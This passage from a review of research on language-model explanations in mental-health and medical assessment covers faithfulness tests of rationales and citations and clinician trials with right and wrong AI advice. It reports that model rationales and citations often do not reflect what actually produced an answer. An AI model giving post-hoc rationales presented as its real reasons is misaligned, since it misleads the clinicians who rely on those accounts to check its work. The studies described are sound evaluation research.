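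*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to examining how a model weighs evidence. The study used 555 research interviews about stressful experiences, in which interviewers did not ask directly about symptoms. The reference diagnoses came from the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview. Five models read each transcript, wrote two or three sentences on whether the person showed signs of a disorder, and then answered yes or no. GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 72% of participants on anxiety disorders, 86% on depression and 81% on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Answering "no" for everyone would have been right for 73%, 85% and 77%.

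The researchers then counted words in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales that referred to symptoms, impaired functioning, or protective factors such as coping and social support. They compared the rationales for people whose disorder the model had missed with those for people whose disorder it had detected. The rationales for missed anxiety and PTSD cases contained more symptom terms. Those for missed anxiety cases also contained more protective terms, while those for missed depression cases contained fewer impairment terms. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues suggest that the model identified the symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be coping.

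A rationale may partly show why the model answered "no". A clinician who reads that a firefighter has flashbacks but works full time and has a supportive wife can see the evidence on both sides and overrule the answer. But the rationale doesn't establish that the job and the marriage produced the "no", because the model could have added them to justify an answer it reached for another reason. A tester could check by deleting the passages about work and marriage and asking again. If the answer became "yes", those details mattered, and a rationale that named them was faithful in that respect. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues did not run this test, and they warn that the rationales may not reflect how the model processed the interview.

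The word counts may also overstate how often the model identified symptoms. The study's sample rationale, which leads to a "no" answer, includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness, or functional impairment". A search that ignores the first word of that phrase would count three symptoms and an impairment. Such errors could explain why, for anxiety, depression and PTSD, the model was less likely to answer "yes" when its rationale contained more symptom terms.

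Sometimes the interview doesn't contain enough evidence for any quotation to justify the answer. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether transcripts, mostly of interviews by a virtual interviewer, contained enough evidence to tell if a participant had a particular symptom. The evidence was insufficient for 82.8% of the 2,744 participant-symptom pairs. Three other models then predicted the symptoms for 87 pairs under four kinds of prompt. Depending on the model and prompt, 69% to 97% of their correct answers lacked sufficient evidence in the transcript.

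Requiring a decisive quotation from the patient did not solve this. Correct answers without sufficient evidence made up 47–54% of all predictions with that prompt, compared with 48–49% with a plain one. Xu and colleagues do not say what led to these answers, but it must have been something other than decisive evidence, perhaps faint hints in the text or a general sense of how common a symptom is.

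The figures partly result from strict rules. The automated reference never found enough evidence that a symptom was absent, so every correct "no symptom" answer counted as unsupported. Still, when the researchers rescored part of the test against human judgements, the average share of unsupported correct answers fell only from 82% to 79%. People were much better than models at detecting deliberate changes to the evidence, such as attributing a symptom to someone else. They identified the intended result in 80–92% of cases, depending on the type of change, while individual models did so in 4–28%. Developers testing whether a rationale discloses an influence should therefore be wary of leaving the judgement to another model.

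Models can also agree on a score while citing different evidence for it. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, asked three small models to estimate anxiety and depression from one- to two-minute recordings of 111 people, and to list the words behind each score. Correlations between the models' scores reached 0.87, but when two models' lists were combined, on average only 7–25% of the distinct words appeared in both. This doesn't prove that the lists misreport what produced the scores, because two models can rely on different words. But Phi-4, a Microsoft model, also listed quite different words when the researchers ran it again (an overlap of 38%), even though its depression scores were nearly the same (an intraclass correlation of about 0.9), which is harder to explain. A list from a single run therefore gives, at best, only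 some of the words that might have affected the score.

### Calculating the score from visible parts

Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, avoid models' explanations altogether because these can be unfaithful or misleading. They have Llama 3.1 70B read an interview and answer 23 questions, each in a separate request and with a number from 0 to 10. Eight questions cover the PHQ-8 symptoms, five cover language, such as how negative it is, and ten cover habits of thought, such as expecting the worst without good reason. A linear regression, fitted to 140 interviews, turns the answers into a predicted total:

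Predicted PHQ-8 total = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₂₃z₂₃

Each z is an answer, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and each b is a regression weight. If the weight for sleep were 1.2 and a client's answer were 1.5 standard deviations above average, sleep would add 1.8 points to her total. This part of the explanation is faithful by construction because nothing else enters the total.

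The average error on the 24-point scale was 2.91 points for 46 test interviews and 2.86 for another 86. When the researchers asked the same model directly how severe the depression was, and converted its answer to the PHQ-8 scale in the same way, the errors were 3.51 and 3.87. Showing the parts of the score therefore did not reduce accuracy here. The choice of questions mattered, because ten questions on unrelated topics such as food and music produced errors of 5.12 and 5.45.

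However, the formula explains only the step from the 23 numbers to the total. The model returns each number without a quotation or a reason, so a clinician who sees a 7 for depressed mood doesn't know what produced it. Lee and colleagues did not have clinical experts check the numbers. One question was also almost useless because 137 of the 140 training interviews received an 8 for self-focused language.

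Their ranking of the questions also may not show how much each answer contributes to the predicted total. Depressed mood ranks first because its answers correlate 0.89 with that total. But the answers overlap heavily, so one can correlate strongly with the total and still have a weight near zero. To see what raised a particular client's score, a clinician needs each weight multiplied by that client's answer. A developer could add quotations for each of the 23 answers, but would then have to test those for faithfulness too.

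### Cited reasons in medical questions

Researchers have run deletion tests more often on medical exam questions, which are short and have one correct answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 questions to six models and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, and for 19.2% of the symptoms.

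The true share of cited concepts that mattered could be higher or lower than the 23.3% found by the deletion test. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so the model can often manage without one of them. Some of the changed answers may also be noise, which the test does not control for. When the researchers reworded the questions and kept every clinical detail, the models still changed between 10% and 51% of their answers. The lack of a control also weakens the finding that removing a concept changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (40% against 21%). Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so almost any edit may change the answer.

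Other researchers blank out one step of the model's written reasoning at a time and count the step as causal if the answer changes (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026). *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind and found that only about a tenth of steps were causal. They also found that deleting a step corrected answers about as often as it spoiled them. Repetition is again a possible reason for the low share of causal steps, since one step may restate another.

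Changing the facts avoids some of these problems. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models with edits such as reversing the severity of a symptom or turning "has" into "does not have". For 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits, neither the written reasoning nor the answer changed. Two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was often correct. The unchanged reasoning is more worrying. If a client's statement "it lifted when my sister came" were changed to "nothing lifted it", a rationale that still described her as brightening up would not reflect the edited interview.

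### Citations that follow the wording

A pointer to a line can be as unfaithful as a written reason. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage the model had not cited, left everything else unchanged, and asked again.

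In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions trained further to find correct answers were more accurate, but their citations were no more faithful overall.

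The altered passage contains part of the answer, so a moved citation proves only that the choice of source follows the wording. That is still a useful warning for interviews, because a client may say "nearly every day" about seeing friends in one line and about low mood in another, and a model that matches words could cite the wrong line. Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control. When they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited that passage again in 79–90% of cases. It had cited the passage every time without the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that those words attracted the citation.

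### Predicting the next answer

A clinician who wants to anticipate errors needs an explanation that helps her predict what the model will do with other clients. Mayne and colleagues measure exactly this. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

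Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They were largest for a diabetes dataset (43% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

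This is the best evidence that models' explanations contain something true about how they answer. But when Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Most of the improvement therefore came from a sensible account of the case, which a good clinician could also supply, and not from the model explaining itself. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

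The cases were short lists of facts, such as age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, each with a yes-or-no answer. An interview is much longer and vaguer, and an item has up to seven possible scores. The predictors were language models rather than clinicians. An explanation may be more useful to a clinician than to a model, or the clinician may stop reading once the quotations look right.

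## Experiments with clinicians making mental-health decisions

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had clinicians rate interviews with and without quotations supplied by a model. There are therefore no direct measurements of whether quotations help clinicians find wrong item scores, how long checking takes, or whether clinicians then rely on the right scores and reject the wrong ones.

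Two kinds of study come close to testing whether quotations help clinicians check and trust AI ratings. In drug trials, companies already use models as second raters of recorded interviews, but they have compared the scores without studying how human raters use them. Other researchers have given clinicians advice from real or supposed AI tools, mostly on treating depression, but the explanations that came with it were not quotations from an interview.

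### Second raters in drug trials

Sponsors of psychiatric drug trials often record the interviews and have an independent rater rescore them, and a language model could rescore every interview. In *From Clinician Training to Scale-Specific Conventions*, DeBonis, Newton and colleagues describe an EMA Wellness system in which GPT-4o scores each MADRS item from the transcript. On 50 interviews, its totals had an ICC of 0.78 with the interviewers' totals. Item scores matched exactly in 70% of cases on average, and 91% were within one point.

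In a typical ten-item interview, then, about three scores would differ, one of them by two points or more. When the scores differed, the model's was higher 66% of the time. DeBonis and colleagues examined the direction of the differences to see whether the model had detected symptoms that the interviewers missed, but a higher score could equally mean that the model had overrated the symptom. Someone has to go back to the interview to tell which, and a quotation might make that quicker. The raters received no feedback from the system, so the study could not test whether quotations help.

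Mind Medicine, a drug company, already uses a second rater in ongoing trials. In *Using Large Language Models for Endpoint Oversight*, Kolar, Pinheiro and colleagues describe Hammy, a set of models the company trained on about 1,500 recorded HAM-A interviews from an earlier trial. Hammy's totals differed from the human raters' by 1.57 points on average. Even so, if the trial had selected participants by Hammy's scores, it would have admitted 21 of the people it excluded and excluded 7 of those it admitted.

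Hammy has scored more than 1,300 interviews in later trials, where the company compares Hammy's scores with each rater's. Hammy's scores come without explanations, although Kolar and colleagues plan to add them. Until then, a supervisor can see that a rater's scores regularly differ from Hammy's by four points, but can't tell which scores are right.

Fodor and colleagues reduce the number of such disputes by ignoring differences no larger than the model's expected error on that item, but no reviewer used the resulting flags in their tests. Vail and colleagues suggest that ADAPTS could serve as a "corrective layer" for human ratings, but their blind rescoring did not test how a clinician would respond to the system's justifications.

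*From free association to free parameters* recommends a procedure for rating the emotional content of patients' narratives. A clinician rates a narrative first, the model rates it second, and someone looks again whenever the scores differ by at least two points. This would make a proper test easier, because the clinician gives a score before seeing the model's, so researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR from the final ratings.

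This procedure cannot catch errors that the clinician and the model share. The study by Lenz and colleagues, with 100 symptoms in each of three simulated interviews, gives an idea of how common these are:

| GPT-5.1's rating | Clinicians' ratings | Symptoms (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | More than 70% of clinicians wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Fewer than 30% of clinicians wrong | 23 |
| Wrong | More than 70% of clinicians wrong | 30 |

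A clinician who made all the common errors and no others could learn from the model on the 12 symptoms in the first row, but would need to reject its ratings on the 23 in the second. On many of the 30 in the last row, the clinician and the model would give the same wrong rating, so no disagreement would prompt the clinician to check again.

Lenz and colleagues have put GPT-5.1's rationale for every symptom online, so much of the material for a trial already exists. Researchers could show some clinicians the model's rating alone and others the rating with quotations, then count how often each group accepted the 12 and rejected the 23. So far, there is only the simulation in which GPT-5.1 settled disagreements between clinicians. *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), the study's press release on the German science news service idw, says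 the simulation does not show whether AI improves assessment in everyday practice.

### Right and wrong advice on antidepressants

The researchers prepared the advice in these experiments themselves, and all the participants had taken part by January 2024, so none of them saw the output of a current language model. The accuracy of the tools is therefore not evidence of how accurate current models are. The findings on how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice are still useful, but researchers need to repeat the experiments with current models, which write more fluently and may be right more often.

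*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative of these experiments, which took place in August 2019. The researchers recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 short online cases about patients with depression and chose a drug for each. Five cases came without advice. The other 12 came with a list of five drugs, one of them highlighted as the recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning model. Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians would not form a general opinion of the model's accuracy.

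Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had placebo explanations, which stated only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes. Feature-based explanations highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. Heuristic-based explanations gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). A clinician's score for a case was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose. The average score without advice was 0.357. The table shows the averages with advice.

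| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All cases with advice | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, but incorrect advice reduced it. Of the four versions of incorrect advice, only the one with the feature-based explanation made accuracy significantly lower than in cases without advice (0.262 against 0.357).

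The experiment gives good evidence that a feature list does not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that the list does extra harm. Clinicians did worse when wrong advice came with the list than when it came alone, but the difference was only 0.036, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.214–0.310 and 0.250–0.345).

Clinicians also ignored much of the model's correct advice. Following a correct recommendation earned a full point, so their average of 0.384 on the cases with correct advice means they followed it in at most 38% of them. Had they always followed the model, they would have averaged 0.667 over the 12 cases. They actually averaged 0.356, almost the same as without advice, because a small average gain on the eight cases with correct advice was offset by a larger average loss on the four with wrong advice. If they had behaved the same way with a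 model that was wrong only one time in ten, they would have averaged about 0.376.

The clinicians' opinions did not reliably reflect their decisions. Their average confidence was between 3.62 and 3.67 on a five-point scale, whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), but the type of explanation made no significant difference to these ratings.

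Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Yet the more familiar clinicians rated the advice as more useful, so the ratings would have wrongly suggested that they relied on it more. They were also somewhat less accurate, so ignoring the advice was not a sign of better judgement.

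### Whether a treatment choice can be wrong

An average of 0.357 is low, given that a clinician who always chose a "fair" drug would have scored 0.5. Part of the reason may be that experts and ordinary prescribers value different things. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a response to the experiment, McCradden (2021) accepts its warning about explanations but questions whether a choice of antidepressant can simply be right or wrong. Patients differ in which side effects they can tolerate, and some cannot afford the drug an expert would pick, so a clinician who prescribes a cheaper one has not necessarily made a mistake.

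McCradden contrasts this with diagnosis, where the patient's preferences do not determine whether a condition is present. An item score is more like a diagnosis than a choice of drug, because a client's preferences do not affect how many days she felt low. The objection would therefore be weaker against a similar experiment with interview ratings, but the researchers would still need better reference ratings than a single rater's.

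McCradden also suggests why the feature-based explanation might be persuasive. Clinicians reach decisions by weighing facts about the individual patient. When a model's explanation lists such facts, the model may seem to have weighed them as a clinician would, although it has estimated only one thing, such as the risk that the patient will stop taking the drug. McCradden proposes making clear exactly what the model estimates and keeping that separate from the clinician's wider judgement.

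This explanation is untested, but it gives some reason for caution about quotations. A client's own words are more specific to her than a list of facts from her history, so a score presented with quotations may look even more like the product of clinical judgement.

### Why a feature list is not a quotation

A feature list names the information that a model supposedly used. For an interview rating, it might read "low mood, poor sleep, little benefit from company". A clinician cannot check this against the client's words, because the list neither quotes them nor shows where to find them. If she is given a quotation from line 41 of the transcript, she can read the lines around it and apply the scale's anchors. She might then discover that the client was talking about last year, or that the client's mood lifted when her sister came.

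The feature lists in the antidepressant experiment were easy to check because each patient's history was only a few lines long and appeared on the same screen. But clinicians could confirm only that the highlighted facts were true, because the lists did not explain why those facts favoured one drug over another. A clinician who has a quotation and the rating scale's anchors can judge for herself whether the quotation supports the score, so quotations might work better than the feature lists did.

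However, the clinicians already had much of the information they needed to reject the wrong advice. Each case description included a contraindication, a reason to avoid certain drugs. For example, one described a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine. Accuracy fell even though the clinicians could see the relevant evidence. A supporting quotation may not prevent this either, particularly if the line that counts against the score is elsewhere in the transcript.

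A real interview is also much longer than these case descriptions. Finding the evidence in the transcript of a 40-minute interview is a large part of the work, so quotations could save far more time there. They could also influence what the clinician reads more strongly, because she is unlikely to search the rest of the transcript for every item. A trial would need full-length interviews to measure either effect.

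### The same summary, from AI or from a colleague

Clinicians can compare a summary of a clinical note with the original, so a summary is closer to a traceable assessment than a drug recommendation is. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers had 83 psychiatrists and trainees, most of them at one Canadian hospital, read the full notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told one group that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the other group, which saw the same text, that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them.

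Two of the four summaries were poor. One left out the patient's side effects and important sources of stress. Two of the four recommendations went against treatment guidelines. Participants rated the summaries and recommendations from 1 to 5 on measures such as accuracy, usefulness and how much they agreed with them. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Good version | Poor version | Difference |
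|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3.60 | 2.95 | 0.65 |
| Recommendation | 3.37 | 1.80 | 1.57 |

Psychiatrists marked down poor recommendations much more than poor summaries, although they could check the summaries against the full note. They may know the guidelines well enough to recognise a bad recommendation at once, but notice an omission only if they read the note closely. Alternatively, they may have noticed the omissions and thought them less serious than wrong treatment. If the first explanation is correct, clinicians reviewing interview ratings will also tend to miss evidence that the model has left out, even with the transcript available.

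The AI label reduced ratings of the summaries from 3.48 to 3.07, by about the same amount for good and poor summaries. It reduced ratings of good recommendations from 3.61 to 3.13 but made little difference to poor ones (1.86 against 1.75), although the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Clinicians with calibrated trust would mark down only the poor output, but the label led these clinicians to undervalue good recommendations.

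The label mattered less for questions that required a comparison with the note. It had no significant effect on ratings of whether the summary included the important information, but its effect on ratings of usefulness was among the largest. Perhaps psychiatrists who check the source rely less on the label when they judge the text. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, and nobody recorded how closely the participants read the notes. All participants also saw the visits in the same order, so the effect of a text's quality is hard to separate from the effect of its position in the series. Because participants only gave ratings, the experiment cannot show whether a poor summary would have changed their treatment decisions.

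### A longer description of the tool

Developers can also give clinicians more information about the tool as a whole. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 420 US family doctors and internists, conducted from May 2023 to January 2024. The physicians imagined using a fictional tool to help decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant to a patient or, in another version, whether to refer the patient for an ADHD assessment. The survey randomly varied the decision, how much information the physicians received about the tool, and whether the tool recommended treatment.

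More information did not significantly change the physicians' confidence or how much they thought the tool had improved the patient's care. Nor did it change their other opinions about using the tool, including how much they relied on their own examination. Kim, Ryan and colleagues had expected it to raise both confidence and the perceived improvement in care. They suggest that physicians who already have too much to read may not benefit from additional text.

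Physicians who had used AI before, or who knew a lot about it, agreed more strongly that MedAssist had improved their confidence (by 0.27 points on a five-point scale), that it had improved the care they provided (by 0.35) and that its result had contributed to their final decision (by about 0.3). They did not report more trust in the tool. Prior experience was not assigned at random, so other differences between the physicians could explain these results.

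In exploratory analyses, physicians considering a prescription reported relying slightly more on their own examination than those considering a referral (a difference of 0.15 points). If clinicians also adjust their checking to the stakes, they might check a score for suicidal thoughts more carefully than one for appetite. However, the survey recorded only what physicians said they would do.

A description of the tool is even less like a quotation than a feature list is, because it contains nothing about the individual patient. Physicians could not use the description of MedAssist to check its advice on Jess. The survey also had no right or wrong recommendations, so it could not test whether the longer description helped physicians tell right ones from wrong ones. Even if it did help, their average confidence could have stayed the same. About 4% of the physicians sampled took part, and they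 may have been more interested in AI than most.

### Counting the decisions that changed

In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to choose an antidepressant before seeing any predictions, which made it possible to see who changed their minds. Thirteen psychiatrists and nine primary care physicians took part in 2022. Each considered three fictional patients, using a different display for each one. Every display showed the predicted chance of remission and the risks of weight gain, sexual problems and fatigue for five drugs.

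One display showed only the probabilities. A second combined them into a ranking, using weights that three senior psychiatrists had chosen. In the third, physicians set the weights themselves with sliders and watched the ranking change.

| Display | Usefulness (1–5) | Average time | Recorded changes of drug | Physicians who reported a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 3.27 | 405 seconds | 26.3% | 54.5% |
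| Experts' weights | 3.41 | 321 seconds | 15.8% | 36.4% |
| Physicians' own weights | 4.18 | 356 seconds | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Physicians clearly preferred to set the weights themselves. The evidence that this led them to change more choices is much weaker, because the percentages correspond to only six changed choices with the sliders, five with the probabilities alone and three with the experts' weights. The differences in time could also be due to chance.

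The rankings came with bars that showed how much each outcome added to a drug's score. Physicians could see how the weights produced the ranking, but they had no evidence to check the probabilities against. There was also no agreed best drug for each patient, so the study cannot show whether the changes were improvements. A physician who switched to another drug for a patient after seeing a high risk of weight gain may have made a better choice or given that risk too much importance.

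The last two columns of the table are the most useful for planning a trial of quotations. Physicians reported changing their choice in 33 of the 66 cases, but the software recorded only 14 changes. It had no first choice on record in another 10 cases, so there were at most 24 changes. Some physicians may have counted a change in their thinking as a change of drug. Because clinicians' own reports could greatly overstate the effect of quotations on their ratings, researchers will need to record the ratings before and after clinicians see the quotations.

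## Experiments on citations and explanations outside mental health

Researchers in other fields have recorded people's decisions before and after showing them an AI's answer with its sources. These experiments measured how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones when they can see the evidence, which nobody has yet measured for interview ratings. None of the experiments involved interviews, and several used members of the public instead of clinicians.

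### An answer with its sources

The experiment most like a review of item scores comes from dermatology. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question from the passages it finds and cites those it used. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a model that a hospital could run on its own computers, to write the answers.

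The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. Llama, which was not given CORA's answer, highlighted the sentences in the passages that were relevant to the question. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the reputation of its source.

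Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
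| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The first row gives the RAIR and the second the RSR. Both were about 64% across all cases, but the columns differ. Physicians who saw no support in the citations nearly always kept their answer when it was right, while those who saw support gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. The "rock bottom" remark has the same weakness when used as evidence for a 3 on the PHQ-8.

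Accuracy rose because CORA was usually right: the published counts imply that its answer was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians would have done even better by accepting every answer. With a less accurate model, the same behaviour could do harm. Suppose clinicians reacted to GPT-5.1's ratings of the simulated interviews by Lenz and colleagues as the physicians reacted to citations that seemed supportive. They would correct about 9 of the 12 common mistakes that the model's ratings could fix, but would also abandon about 15 of the 23 correct ratings that the model contradicted.

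### Did the citations cause it?

Each physician judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer, so support was not assigned at random. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously and judged them supportive for that reason. Physicians who were unsure of their own answer may also have been more likely both to see support and to switch answers. Either would produce the pattern in the table even if the citations had no influence.

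No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether the citations made physicians more or less likely to adopt its right answers or resist its wrong ones.

The study also had no group that reconsidered without help, so some of the improvement could come from taking a second look. This is unlikely to account for much of it, because in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, the physician never found the right answer on reconsidering. However, these may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong answer may have kept the physician from finding the right one.

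The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for resistance is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. These intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The questions also suited the system, because Chanda and colleagues used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. An interview often lacks the evidence needed to rate an item, and a clinician would have to notice when it is missing.

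Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with four kinds of evidence: passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, and no passages. The same design would work for item scores. A wrong score of 4 on Reported Sadness could be shown with a remark about sadness that fits several scores, with the line from the interview that counts against it, or with no quotation.

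### When an explanation makes bad advice worse

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, randomly assigned what people saw. They had 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, choose drugs for 15 patients each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each patient, students divided 100 points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. Their pay depended on how many points they gave the right drug. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the cases in the test bank, and the students got 61.7% right in a separate test beforehand.

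About half of the students also received an explanation. For example, for a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack, GPT-4o generated an argument for atorvastatin that compared his cholesterol and triglyceride values with the recommended levels. The explanation resembles a rationale more than a quotation because it repeats facts the student can already see in the case description and adds an argument.

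The table shows the average number of points students gave the right drug after the advice. A student's "first choice" is the drug they gave the most points before the advice.

| First choice | Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| All students | Right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
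| All students | Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. GPT-4o was right in nearly three-quarters of cases, so the students gained 3.3 points on average. If these two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time.

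The average doesn't show how much confidence students lost when they had started with the right drug and then received wrong advice. Even without an explanation, the advice led them to give up most of their confidence in that drug, leaving only 35.7 points on it. When the advice came with an explanation, their points on the drug fell by a further 14.4.

### How a persuasive explanation inflates belief

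Khanna and colleagues describe the effect with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Each drug receives a weight:

Weight of the recommended drug = prior belief × μ × e^(λq)

Weight of each other drug = prior belief × (1 − μ) ÷ 4

Here μ is the AI's accuracy, about 0.73, and 4 is the number of drugs a wrong recommendation could name. The factor e^(λq) is the added influence of the explanation, where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily the reader is swayed. Dividing each weight by the sum of all five gives the new beliefs. Without an explanation, this factor is 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating.

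Suppose a student gives the right drug 60 points and each of the others 10, and the AI recommends one of the others. A student who updates correctly ends up with 55 points on the AI's drug and 30 on the right one. If an explanation doubles the weight of the recommendation, those figures become 71 and 20. If the AI had recommended the right drug, the same doubling would have raised that drug only from 94 points to 97. A persuasive explanation therefore helps a student who was already right only slightly when the AI is right, and hurts them much more when it is wrong, which is the pattern in the experiment.

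The formula assumes that explanations seem equally good whether the advice is right or wrong, because a language model can argue fluently for either. That is plausible for an argument about drugs but less so for a quotation, which a clinician can check against the transcript. For her, q should fall when the quotation is poor evidence, but only if she checks it and the quotation can reveal the error.

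The researchers also used the model to estimate, from each student's change of mind, how accurate the student seemed to think GPT-4o was. With explanations, this estimate averaged 88.2% when the advice was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both above the true figure. The paper emphasizes this gap, but most of it was there without explanations, when the averages were 83.9% and 75.8%. Explanations raised the averages by three or four points.

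Half of the students saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to protect students from wrong advice, but they report the opposite, because explanations of wrong advice lowered the points students gave the right drug by 6.6 with probabilities and by 3.1 without. The difference between these two losses is within the range of chance. The probabilities also did not leave students worse off, because students who saw them gave the right drug more points to begin with. When the first recommendation was wrong and came with an explanation, they still gave the right drug 11.6 points, compared with 7.3 among students who saw a single recommendation.

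### Passages from the source, or an account of them

A traceable assessment gives the clinician both a rationale and quotations, so it matters which she uses to check the score. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, though with members of the public. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had asked a model for plausible errors, so that on average 30% of the details were wrong.

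The first group could read the full article. The second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer. The third saw only an AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
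|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 41% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), and people were equally confident in their judgements. But those who read the explanation missed more than half of the errors. They also had more trust in the AI that had extracted the details (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups). Because the explanation was also the fastest tool to use, a developer who measured only accuracy, confidence and speed would conclude that it was the best.

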